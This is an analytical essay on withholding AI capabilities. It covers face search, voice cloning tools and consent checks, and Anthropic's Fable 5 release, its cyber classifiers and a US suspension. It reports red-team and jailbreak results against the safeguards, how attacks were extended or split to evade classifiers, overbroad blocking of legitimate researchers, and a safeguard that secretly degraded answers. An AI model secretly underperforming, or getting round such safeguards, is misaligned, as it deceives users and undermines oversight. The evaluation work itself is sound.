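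BuzzFeed News later obtained records showing that employees of 1,803 publicly funded US agencies had run nearly 340,000 Clearview searches by February 2020. In March 2023 the company's chief executive told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million, and that its collection had grown to 30 billion images. The later search total is the company's own figure, and the two totals may not cover the same users. Even so, police use of face search almost certainly grew during the years when Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stayed out.

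Courts and regulators have restricted Clearview more than the example of its competitors did. In 2022 it settled a case under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data. It agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses in the United States, and to stop supplying Illinois police for five years. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million that year, and the Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the European Union and was not subject to EU rules. In 2025 an American judge approved a settlement that gave people in the database a claim to 23% of the company's value, because Clearview did not have the cash to pay them. None of these actions stopped Clearview from selling to police in other states.

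PimEyes, founded in Poland, offers face search to anyone who pays a subscription. It tells customers to search only for themselves, but has no dependable way to check that they do. Its owner told the American broadcaster NPR in October 2023 that it held nearly three billion faces and handled about 118,000 searches a day. At that rate, nine days of PimEyes searches would match the total Clearview had reported for US police. A German state regulator opened proceedings against PimEyes in December 2022. In 2023 the company blocked searches for children's faces.

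Google had been able to build something similar long before. Eric Schmidt, then its chairman, said in 2011 that face recognition was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. Small companies took several years to offer the public an equivalent, a far longer delay than the one that followed GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that a face search engine needs a huge collection of pictures as well as an algorithm, and large companies risked more than start-ups by copying pictures without permission.

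But the delay was over by the time Google and the others made their promises. Amazon's moratorium also withheld a less intrusive tool than Clearview. Police used Rekognition to search their own mugshots, whereas Clearview let them search for people who had never been arrested. It is unknown how many departments bought Clearview after losing Rekognition.

### Voice Engine and the changes OpenAI asked for

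Voice cloning raised the same difficulty for OpenAI. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, which the company published on 29 March 2024, previewed Voice Engine, a model that produces new speech in a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI was "choosing to preview but not widely release this technology at this time". The US presidential election was about seven months away, and in January voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting.

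Voice Engine was already in wide use. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) reports that the company first developed it in late 2022 and used it from September 2023 for the spoken replies in ChatGPT. Two months later, OpenAI offered developers six preset voices, each made from a 15-second sample by a professional actor. The model is not trained separately for each speaker. It starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result sounds like the person in the sample reading the requested text. Anyone who can give the model a sample can therefore clone any voice they have a recording of, so OpenAI let the public use only the finished voices.

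The company asked other people to make four changes:

- banks should phase out voice as a way for customers to get into their accounts;
- governments and others should explore policies to protect people's voices;
- the public should learn what AI can do, including that it can deceive them;
- developers and platforms should speed up work on tracing where audio and video came from.

OpenAI also described its own safeguards. A small group of partners had agreed to get each speaker's explicit consent, to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and not to let their own users make clones. OpenAI watermarked the audio with a hidden signal to identify its source, and monitored how partners used the model. It thought any broad release should add a check that the original speaker was knowingly taking part, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

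One partner, a neuroscience institute in Rhode Island, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. The doctors took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. A strict consent check could block this benefit, since a patient who can no longer speak clearly cannot read out a consent statement.

OpenAI described the four social changes as steps it wanted to encourage. It did not promise to release the model if they happened or to withhold it if they didn't, only to make "a more informed decision about whether and how to deploy". The consent check and the no-go list were closer to release conditions, because OpenAI could build both without anyone's help.

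### What OpenAI offers now

BGR noted in 2025 that Voice Engine was still unreleased more than a year after the preview. The capability then reached customers through newer models. In December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to the Custom Voices feature, which OpenAI limited to eligible customers for safety reasons. Companies had to ask OpenAI's sales staff for access.

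The limit was still in place in late October 2026, according to OpenAI's developer guide. An approved organisation can make up to 20 voices from recordings of no more than 60 seconds each. The speaker must also record a fixed sentence of consent, and the system rejects the sample if the two voices do not match. Any developer can now create an artificial voice from a written description, such as "a warm adult voice", but must not ask for an imitation of a named person. OpenAI tells developers to preserve any watermarks. The guide does not mention a no-go list, although OpenAI could have one without disclosing it.

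OpenAI thus kept the consent check it had described in 2024 and settled the open question of broad release with permanent vetting. It did not wait for banks to stop using voice to authenticate customers. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as authority to move large sums.

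The consent check is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI publishes the sentence in advance. Someone could use another company's cloning tool to fake a recording of the sentence in a stolen voice, and the recording would match the stolen sample. A sentence that changed each time and had to be spoken at once would be harder to fake, but a fast enough cloning tool could still produce it. Vetting customers probably does more than this check to keep fraudsters out.

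### Two models that stayed in the laboratory

Meta and Microsoft had made similar decisions about models of their own.

| | Voicebox | Voice Engine | VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Public announcement | June 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
| Length of voice sample | 2 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 to 10 seconds in demonstrations |
| Access to cloning | None for the public | Selected partners | None for the public |
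| Safeguards the developer described for wider use | A detector of the model's output | Consent check, barred voices | Speaker's approval, detector of synthetic speech |

Meta trained Voicebox on more than 50,000 hours of audiobooks by removing stretches of speech and having the model fill them in from the surrounding sound and the text. To clone a voice, a user supplies a short recording and the model treats the new sentence as the missing part. According to Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), a speech recogniser got 1.9% of Voicebox's words wrong, compared with 5.9% for Microsoft's first VALL-E model. Meta withheld the model and code because of "the potential risks of misuse" and did not say what would lead it to release them. It did publish a paper describing the method, along with a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

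The paper helped others to build what Meta was withholding. In October 2024, 16 months after the paper, researchers in Shanghai published F5-TTS, a downloadable model that clones voices by a similar fill-in method. Other open models could already clone voices by then, so Meta achieved a delay of at most 16 months. In December 2023 Meta opened a public demonstration of a successor, Audiobox. The demonstration was no longer available as of February 2026, according to a note added to the announcement (Meta, 2023).

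Microsoft made the strongest claim about quality. VALL-E 2 breaks sound into numbered codes and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts words. The first VALL-E sometimes got stuck repeating a code, so VALL-E 2 tracks recent repetitions and changes how it chooses the next code when there are too many. It also predicts codes in groups, which shortens the sequence and speeds up the work. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that it was the first such system to reach "human parity". Microsoft defined this by three comparisons with genuine recordings:

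WER(real) − WER(model) > 0

CMOS(model) − CMOS(real) > 0

SMOS(model) − SMOS(real) > 0

WER is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, CMOS is listeners' rating of how natural the speech sounds, and SMOS is their rating of how closely it resembles the speaker. VALL-E 2 had to beat the real recordings on all three, and did so on two standard collections of read speech. Read speech is easier to imitate than the speech of a frightened grandson on a bad telephone line, but a bad line also hides a clone's faults.

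According to Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, the company does not plan to build VALL-E 2 into a product or let the public use it. But Microsoft says a version for real-world use should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech.

Microsoft was less consistent than this suggests. In August 2025 it published VibeVoice, an open model for producing long conversations in several voices. It removed the code within weeks because people had used it in unintended ways, but copies remained in circulation.

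### What anyone could buy

Voice cloning was on sale before any of these three announcements. ElevenLabs, the best-known supplier, launched a test version in early 2023, and investors valued it at $1.1 billion a year later, Entrepreneur reported. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups already sold similar technology, some of it to the general public. Unlike GPT-2, which was ahead of its imitators when OpenAI withheld it, Voice Engine had no lead over its competitors, at least in availability.

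The American non-profit Consumer Reports tested what these suppliers did to prevent misuse. Its researchers chose six free or cheap services with a range of safeguards and tried to clone a colleague's voice on each, using publicly available online audio. They succeeded easily on four: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four only asked the user to tick a box or make a similar statement claiming the right to clone the voice (Brookman, 2025, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee).

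The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required the speaker to say something aloud. The researchers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer when the service asked for live speech, according to NBC Miami, which describes only Descript's check as somewhat effective. Descript required a specific statement of consent that a fraudster would be unlikely to have recorded. But the fraudster could have generated that statement with one of the four services that had no check, so even the best safeguard in the test depended on competitors adopting one too.

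Two of the six services therefore had a technical consent check, and one of those checks resisted a simple trick. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that the other four "fail to take basic steps". The test shows that a person with no technical skill could clone a stranger's voice in early 2025 for $5 or less, though it doesn't describe the market as a whole, because Consumer Reports picked the services to show different practices. Four of the six services, including Descript, required only a name or an email address to open an account, so investigators might struggle to trace a fake to its maker.

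Consumer Reports recommended most of the measures OpenAI had listed a year earlier, including consent checks, watermarks and a block on the voices of famous people. It also wanted companies to collect credit card details, refuse to generate phrases common in scams, and offer a tool that recognises their own output. A company can take these inexpensive measures alone, but ending voice checks at banks depends on the banks.

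### Open models and voice fraud

Fraudsters can also turn to open models, whose use no company can monitor. In March 2025 the American start-up Sesame published a speech model that could clone a voice in under a minute, with no safeguard beyond a request not to imitate people without consent. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS, which needs only three seconds of sample audio. In Claburn's report on the Consumer Reports study for *The Register*, the study's author acknowledged that open tools complicate matters but still thought it worthwhile for companies to add safeguards.

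The fraud cases support her. In the great majority of those Brookman describes, which also include fake celebrity endorsements, criminals used commercial tools instead of building their own. The man behind the fake Biden calls used ElevenLabs, a commercial tool. If criminals mostly use the easiest product, a consent check on that product stops some of them, even though a determined one can download a model.

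Voice fraud predates all of the withheld models. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about $240,000 to Hungary because he believed he was talking to his boss. In 2024 Consumer Reports asked people about calls that imitated someone they knew. One respondent, with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work, fell for a call that sounded like his nephew. Another went to the bank for $5,000 and refused to believe the teller who told her it was a scam.

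In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been sending AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior US officials. That summer someone used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers. By then, Brookman reports, scammers could also use software that changed their voice and face during a live call, so they no longer had to prepare every sentence in advance.

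These cases show that voice cloning fraud happens, but not how common it is. Victims can rarely prove that a voice was a clone. Scammers were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before the technology existed, and a worried grandparent may mistake a roughly similar voice for their grandchild's. Official figures for impersonation fraud usually do not count calls that used AI separately.

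### Did withholding make any difference?

The sceptics are right that OpenAI's restraint did not limit access to voice cloning, since a fraudster in March 2024 could get a cloned voice for a few dollars. Their case is almost as strong for face recognition, because police already had Clearview and other suppliers.

Withholding a better tool may also reduce harm from scammers who already have a poor one. Commey's calculation of whom withholding delays leaves this out, because it counts each actor as either having a capability or lacking it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that scammers make 100,000 calls a year with existing cloning tools and deceive someone on 1% of them, which gives 1,000 victims. If a better and more convenient product led them to make 10% more calls and raised their success rate to 1.2%, there would be 1,320 victims. Withholding that product would spare 320 people a year,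 even though every scammer could already clone voices.

Quality is probably the weakest reason to expect such an effect, because commercial clones were already good enough to fool close relatives and OpenAI never published a comparison with its rivals. Integration is a better reason. OpenAI could have added cloning to ChatGPT, where a great many people would have come across it, and combined it with a conversational model. When it introduced the spoken version of GPT-4o in 2024, it restricted the model to preset voices. A scammer who wanted a machine to talk to victims in a relative's voice had to combine tools from other suppliers.

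The same reasoning applies to face search. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and identified strangers on the street. They showed that anyone with some programming skill could get the parts, but combining them still took work. If Google had built face search into every Android phone, identifying a stranger would have taken one tap. Restraint by the largest companies may have kept down the number of casual users. That matters more for stalking than for police work, because a stalker is less likely than a police force to have a budget and technical staff.

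Researchers could test some of this. A blind listening test over a telephone line, comparing Voice Engine with the products on sale in March 2024, would show whether OpenAI was withholding better clones than people could already buy. If voice companies watermarked their output and offered a detector, as Consumer Reports recommends, investigators could run it on recordings of scam calls and count how many came from each product. If one service then introduced a real consent check, researchers could compare the counts before and after. If that service's share of scam calls fell but the total stayed the same, the scammers had moved to another tool, and OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine probably saved few people. If the total fell too, making cloning less convenient deters some scammers, and withholding by a large supplier could have prevented some fraud.

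The useful evidence on the police moratoria is in purchasing records and search logs. Researchers would need to know which departments used Rekognition before June 2020, whether they bought a replacement, and how many searches they ran in the years before and after. Comparing these departments with similar ones that had never used Amazon's service would help separate the effect of the moratorium from the general growth in face search. Many of these records belong to public bodies, so researchers could request them without Amazon's cooperation.

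## Claude Mythos Preview and the release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's condition for releasing Mythos-level capability depended mostly on its own engineers, whereas OpenAI, when it previewed Voice Engine, hoped for changes that only banks, governments and other companies could make. Anthropic stated its condition on 7 April 2026 and declared it met 63 days later, on 9 June, so outsiders can compare the condition with what the company had in place by then.

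### What Anthropic promised in April

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview. It wrote that before releasing other models of that class, it needed to make progress on safeguards that would "detect and block" the most dangerous outputs. Taken literally, this required only progress, but in June Anthropic described it as a promise about safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", which is a much stricter condition.

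The announcement answered only one of the five questions that make a release condition checkable, the one about harm, and answered it only roughly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a technical report published the same day, is more exact and sorts cyber requests into three groups. Prohibited uses, such as building computer worms, are almost never innocent. High-risk dual uses, such as writing programs that exploit a flaw, have legitimate purposes but could do significant damage. Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, are often harmless. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses in any generally released model with strong cyber abilities, and high-risk dual uses "in many or most cases". A tester would know from this what to try, but not how hard it should be to get past the block.

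Anthropic chose to add the new safeguards, and no written rule determined when they would be good enough. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattack, and the risk report that accompanied the system card dealt with misbehaviour by the model itself. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet regulators' requirements, does cover cyberattack. But in June Anthropic placed even Mythos 5 in the lower of the framework's two cyber tiers, which is for models that still need human input to complete large operations.

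The company had set a more definite condition for internal use. Before it made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available inside the company on 24 February, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. This was its first such review.

### Nine weeks of preparation

The week after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, with safeguards that blocked prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic said that what it learned from using these safeguards would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models. During training, it had also experimented with ways to limit Opus 4.7's cyber abilities relative to its other skills. Testing safeguards on a weaker model first makes sense because an attacker who defeats them gets a less dangerous model, while the developer still learns how the classifiers handle real customers'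 requests. Anthropic did not say what result would count as success.

The trial safeguards were weak against a persistent attacker. For Fable 5's launch, Anthropic built an automated red team that tried to get each model to complete short cyber tasks. Each run could last up to 400 conversation turns, and the red team could rewind or start again when blocked. With each model's normal safeguards on, it completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on its successor, Opus 4.8. Many of the tasks were simple, but the April safeguards would probably not have held for long if Anthropic had released a Mythos-class model with them.

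When it launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Anthropic repeated that models as capable as Mythos "require stronger cyber safeguards before they can be generally released" (9to5Mac, 2026). It said it was making swift progress, and *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that it expected to release such models to all customers within weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic said that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

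These statements are hard to reconcile, but one plausible reading is that Anthropic decided in June that strong safeguards were enough for a release and precision could wait. On 2 June it said that making safeguards both strong and precise was difficult because attackers and defenders use the same cyber skills. It admitted that the safeguards it launched on 9 June were not precise. It had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and planned to reduce false alarms afterwards. This reading is compatible with the April condition, which did not mention precision. But since Anthropic had never published a test, outsiders could not tell what the safeguards could do on 9 June that they could not do a week earlier.

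### One model with two names

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's cyber protection follows the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A probe monitors the model's internal activity, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks generated by its automated red team. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it thought such tasks would make widespread abuse possible.

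Other classifiers screen for requests about biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifiers flag, and the user receives a notice. Developers using Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have an Opus model answer instead.

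When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A researcher whose harmless request is flagged therefore still gets an answer from a good model, while an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered the public. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, but this is true only as long as the classifiers work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that the underlying model was at least as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld in April.

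| Test with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Average steps completed, out of 16, in attacking the engine that runs web code in Chrome | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 |
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw and gained at least some control over memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
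| Known flaws reproduced from a short description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

AISI also found the two Mythos models about equally capable. Both could complete a simulated attack on a company network, and Mythos 5 did so in six of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was better at attacking a simulated industrial control system, completing the attack in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never completed it. Neither simulation included human defenders.

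Anthropic also now requires all traffic on Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who reach them through other companies' platforms. An attacker can split a task into many requests that each look innocent, and stored records let Anthropic examine them together. The company promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

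In April, Anthropic had judged that the catastrophic risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. It was less sure about Mythos 5. In one exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, used the model for up to 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against an engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is weak evidence of how much the model helped, because there were only six pairs and no comparison group worked without it. Anthropic still responded by having Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests, a much broader restriction than its earlier block on questions about bioweapons.

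### The evidence that the safeguards were robust enough

Anthropic published its test results for the cyber safeguards on the day of the release.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
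| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | A Firefox exploit, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
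| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | Harmful single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | None answered |
| Anthropic's automated red team | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

The best-known result is that testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, almost all of which they spent attacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic had given that model the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe, so the result is relevant to Fable 5, though the two systems were not identical. The testers also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. Even under realistic conditions, 1,000 hours without a success would be compatible with about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar work.

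The partner's result is also weaker than it sounds, because the partner used jailbreaks already in circulation. Fable 5 answered none of the partner's harmful requests, but AISI's experts needed only a few hours to develop a new jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. Blocking known jailbreaks is worthwhile because it keeps out casual attackers, but the release condition concerned a capability that Anthropic expected skilled and well-funded criminals to want.

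After about two more days, AISI had extended its jailbreak to longer tasks. It sometimes got Fable 5 to take several malicious steps with software tools, but could not reliably get it to carry out a complete attack. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a person use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". By that definition, AISI had made progress towards one but had not achieved it. It was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI also cautioned that it had worked under time pressure and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so the hours it spent do not measure how strong the safeguards were.

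Anthropic came closest to defining how much protection was enough when it said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It gave this rough standard only on release day and did not specify whether "withstand" meant preventing every jailbreak or only universal ones. Trajectory Labs' roughly ten days of work suggest that the safeguards met the weaker standard of preventing universal jailbreaks, but AISI's attack had not been running long enough to settle the question.

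The strongest evidence is the comparison with Anthropic's earlier models, because each model was tested with the same automated attacker. Its success rate fell from 57% on Opus 4.8 to 5% on Fable 5. FAR.AI's independent tests in July, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, support this result. Together, these results are good evidence that the new safeguards were far harder to break than the old ones, but weaker evidence that they would "reliably prevent misuse".

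Anthropic also tested the classifiers on undisguised attempts to exploit Chrome's code engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs similarly found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared, as well as to risky words. This helps against someone who splits an attack into smaller tasks, but Fable 5 may do some of the early work before a classifier intervenes.

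Anthropic itself judged that the condition was met, and no outsider had to agree. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

### Scientists and security workers locked out

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a handover to Opus 4.8, but that average doesn't show how often it happened to the people most affected. A biologist would have triggered a classifier on most working questions, while someone who uses Fable 5 to edit contracts may never trigger one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that sent users to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. The figure also includes both correct and false flags, so nobody can calculate from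 it how often the classifiers were wrong.

Anthropic did not dispute the complaint. Penn told Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer mistaken handovers over time. The planned trusted access programme for biologists would at first admit only a few researchers. Penn had no clear timeline for the wider programme that would admit more security workers.

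Blocking broadly was a defensible way to handle uncertainty, because a block that is too narrow could let through an attack that nobody can undo, while Anthropic can correct one that is too broad, and blocked users still have Opus 4.8. But the policy put much of the burden of an early release on legitimate researchers. They would have lost nothing in their own fields if Anthropic had waited for more precise classifiers, because Fable 5 was not helping them there anyway, though everyone else would have gone without the model for longer.

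### The hidden limits on AI research

One of Fable 5's original safeguards allowed Anthropic to make answers worse, without telling users, when they asked for help building cutting-edge AI, such as the systems that train large models or the chips they run on. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, the methods included rewriting the request, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and making small changes to its training.

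Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It added that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

Researchers were furious, mainly about the secrecy. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work without telling the user. Fortune (2026) quoted another critic who thought concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic made the safeguard visible by sending these requests to an Opus model with a notice, as it did with cyber requests. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’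 AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

The reversal mattered partly because a poor answer caused by a hidden safeguard looks like an ordinary mistake, so users can't report it as a false alarm. An outside tester might also conclude that the model is incapable of something it can do. Anyone checking a release condition needs to know which safeguard produced which result.

Making the limits visible did not satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop them altogether. *The Batch* compared them to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival software on Windows. Anthropic's safety argument may be sincere, but a company worried only about competitors would have chosen the same restriction, so the restriction is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

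### Did money set the date?

Nolan noted that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. The model cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, which AISI called the strongest fully public model it had tested on cyber tasks. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that Anthropic's investors and rivals influenced the release date more than its classifiers did.

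The order of events gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic announced on 28 May that the release was weeks away, before it had finished testing or was willing to say that adequate safeguards existed. A company that has promised customers a product within weeks is under pressure to find its safeguards adequate. Anthropic also wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

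Penn said that confidence in the guardrails determined the timing. The automated attacker's success rate fell sharply within a few weeks, which is consistent with this. The breadth of the blocks is weaker evidence, because very broad classifiers would suit both a cautious company and one in a hurry to launch. Dated results from Anthropic's internal tests would be more informative. If staff set a target for the safeguards in April and the company released the model after they met it, the listing was probably a coincidence. If staff chose the target in late May, the listing would look much more like a deadline.

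### Redrawing the boundaries after release

On 12 June Anthropic suspended both models in response to a US government order, and it restored them on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In July Anthropic also published the detailed description of prohibited cyber uses that it had not given in April. The prohibited group now included ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, data theft, and attacks on the internet's basic infrastructure. Exploit writing and penetration testing remained in the high-risk group, which Anthropic would block until it had better ways to confirm who was asking. It wanted to allow debugging, patching and the analysis of captured malware.

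Fable 5 still blocked some of that permitted work because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the classifier to stop requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other companies' widely available models could not easily find, but not flaws that those models could easily find. This follows from judging harm by uplift, and it lets defenders use Fable 5 for routine work. It also means that Fable 5 is allowed to do more each time a rival's public model gets better at finding flaws.

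The draft severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic published in the same post works similarly. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner can already find the flaw.

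In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It acknowledged that the launch version had blocked requests that were "almost certainly benign" and said the new version better distinguished them from dangerous ones. It illustrated the change with a diagram rather than error rates.

The next version, Fable 5.1, would reduce interventions further, with 85% fewer on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Customers had pressed for this change. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

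A fall of 85% could mean that the classifiers had become more accurate, or that Anthropic had accepted more risk. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers each caught. Anthropic's account of the cyber safeguards suggests greater accuracy. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattack, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, and it still reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. It also reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. In June the corresponding claim had been about universal jailbreaks. The later claim is easier to satisfy, because a universal jailbreak that is hard to discover and use might fall below the critical level.

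By November, the split between Fable and Mythos had become permanent. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model, and security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, through separate verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives one measure of how much the safeguards now affect ordinary users. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to interventions by the safeguards. The gap is tiny, though it would probably be larger for a biologist designing proteins.

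Anthropic has also loosened the retention rule. It is preparing a system that would run automated safety checks on records kept on the customer's own computers, so that Anthropic would not need to store them. Until that is ready, some verified security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data can continue without retention on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has vetted these customers, but neither the June safeguard nor its replacement currently applies to them.

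The handover to a weaker model has also become less protective. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass flagged requests to the newest Opus model. In June that was Opus 4.8, which could rarely write a working Firefox exploit. By November it was Opus 5.5, which, without its safeguards, scored 67.6% on a test of multi-step cyberattacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. If Fable still hands over requests in the same way, an attacker's flagged request now goes to a model with Mythos-level skills, and only Opus's own safeguards can block it.

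## The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and who decides that safeguards suffice

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic alone decided that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for public release. Three days later the US government in effect overruled the company, and for 18 days officials controlled who could use the model. Neither side had published a standard that the safeguards had to meet.

### From launch to return

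Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Claude, found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

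Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complied but believed the order was a misunderstanding, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a post of the same name, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm.

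This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm adds that customers could not easily have enforced the rule themselves. Many had built Claude into software that sends it requests automatically, so an American company could have broken the rule whenever a foreign employee used one of those tools.

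On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, mostly ones that run or defend critical American infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government was worried about who would use the model, because it could vet the users of Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

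### What Lutnick wrote and what officials said

In his first letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology a foreign military's intelligence service could use.

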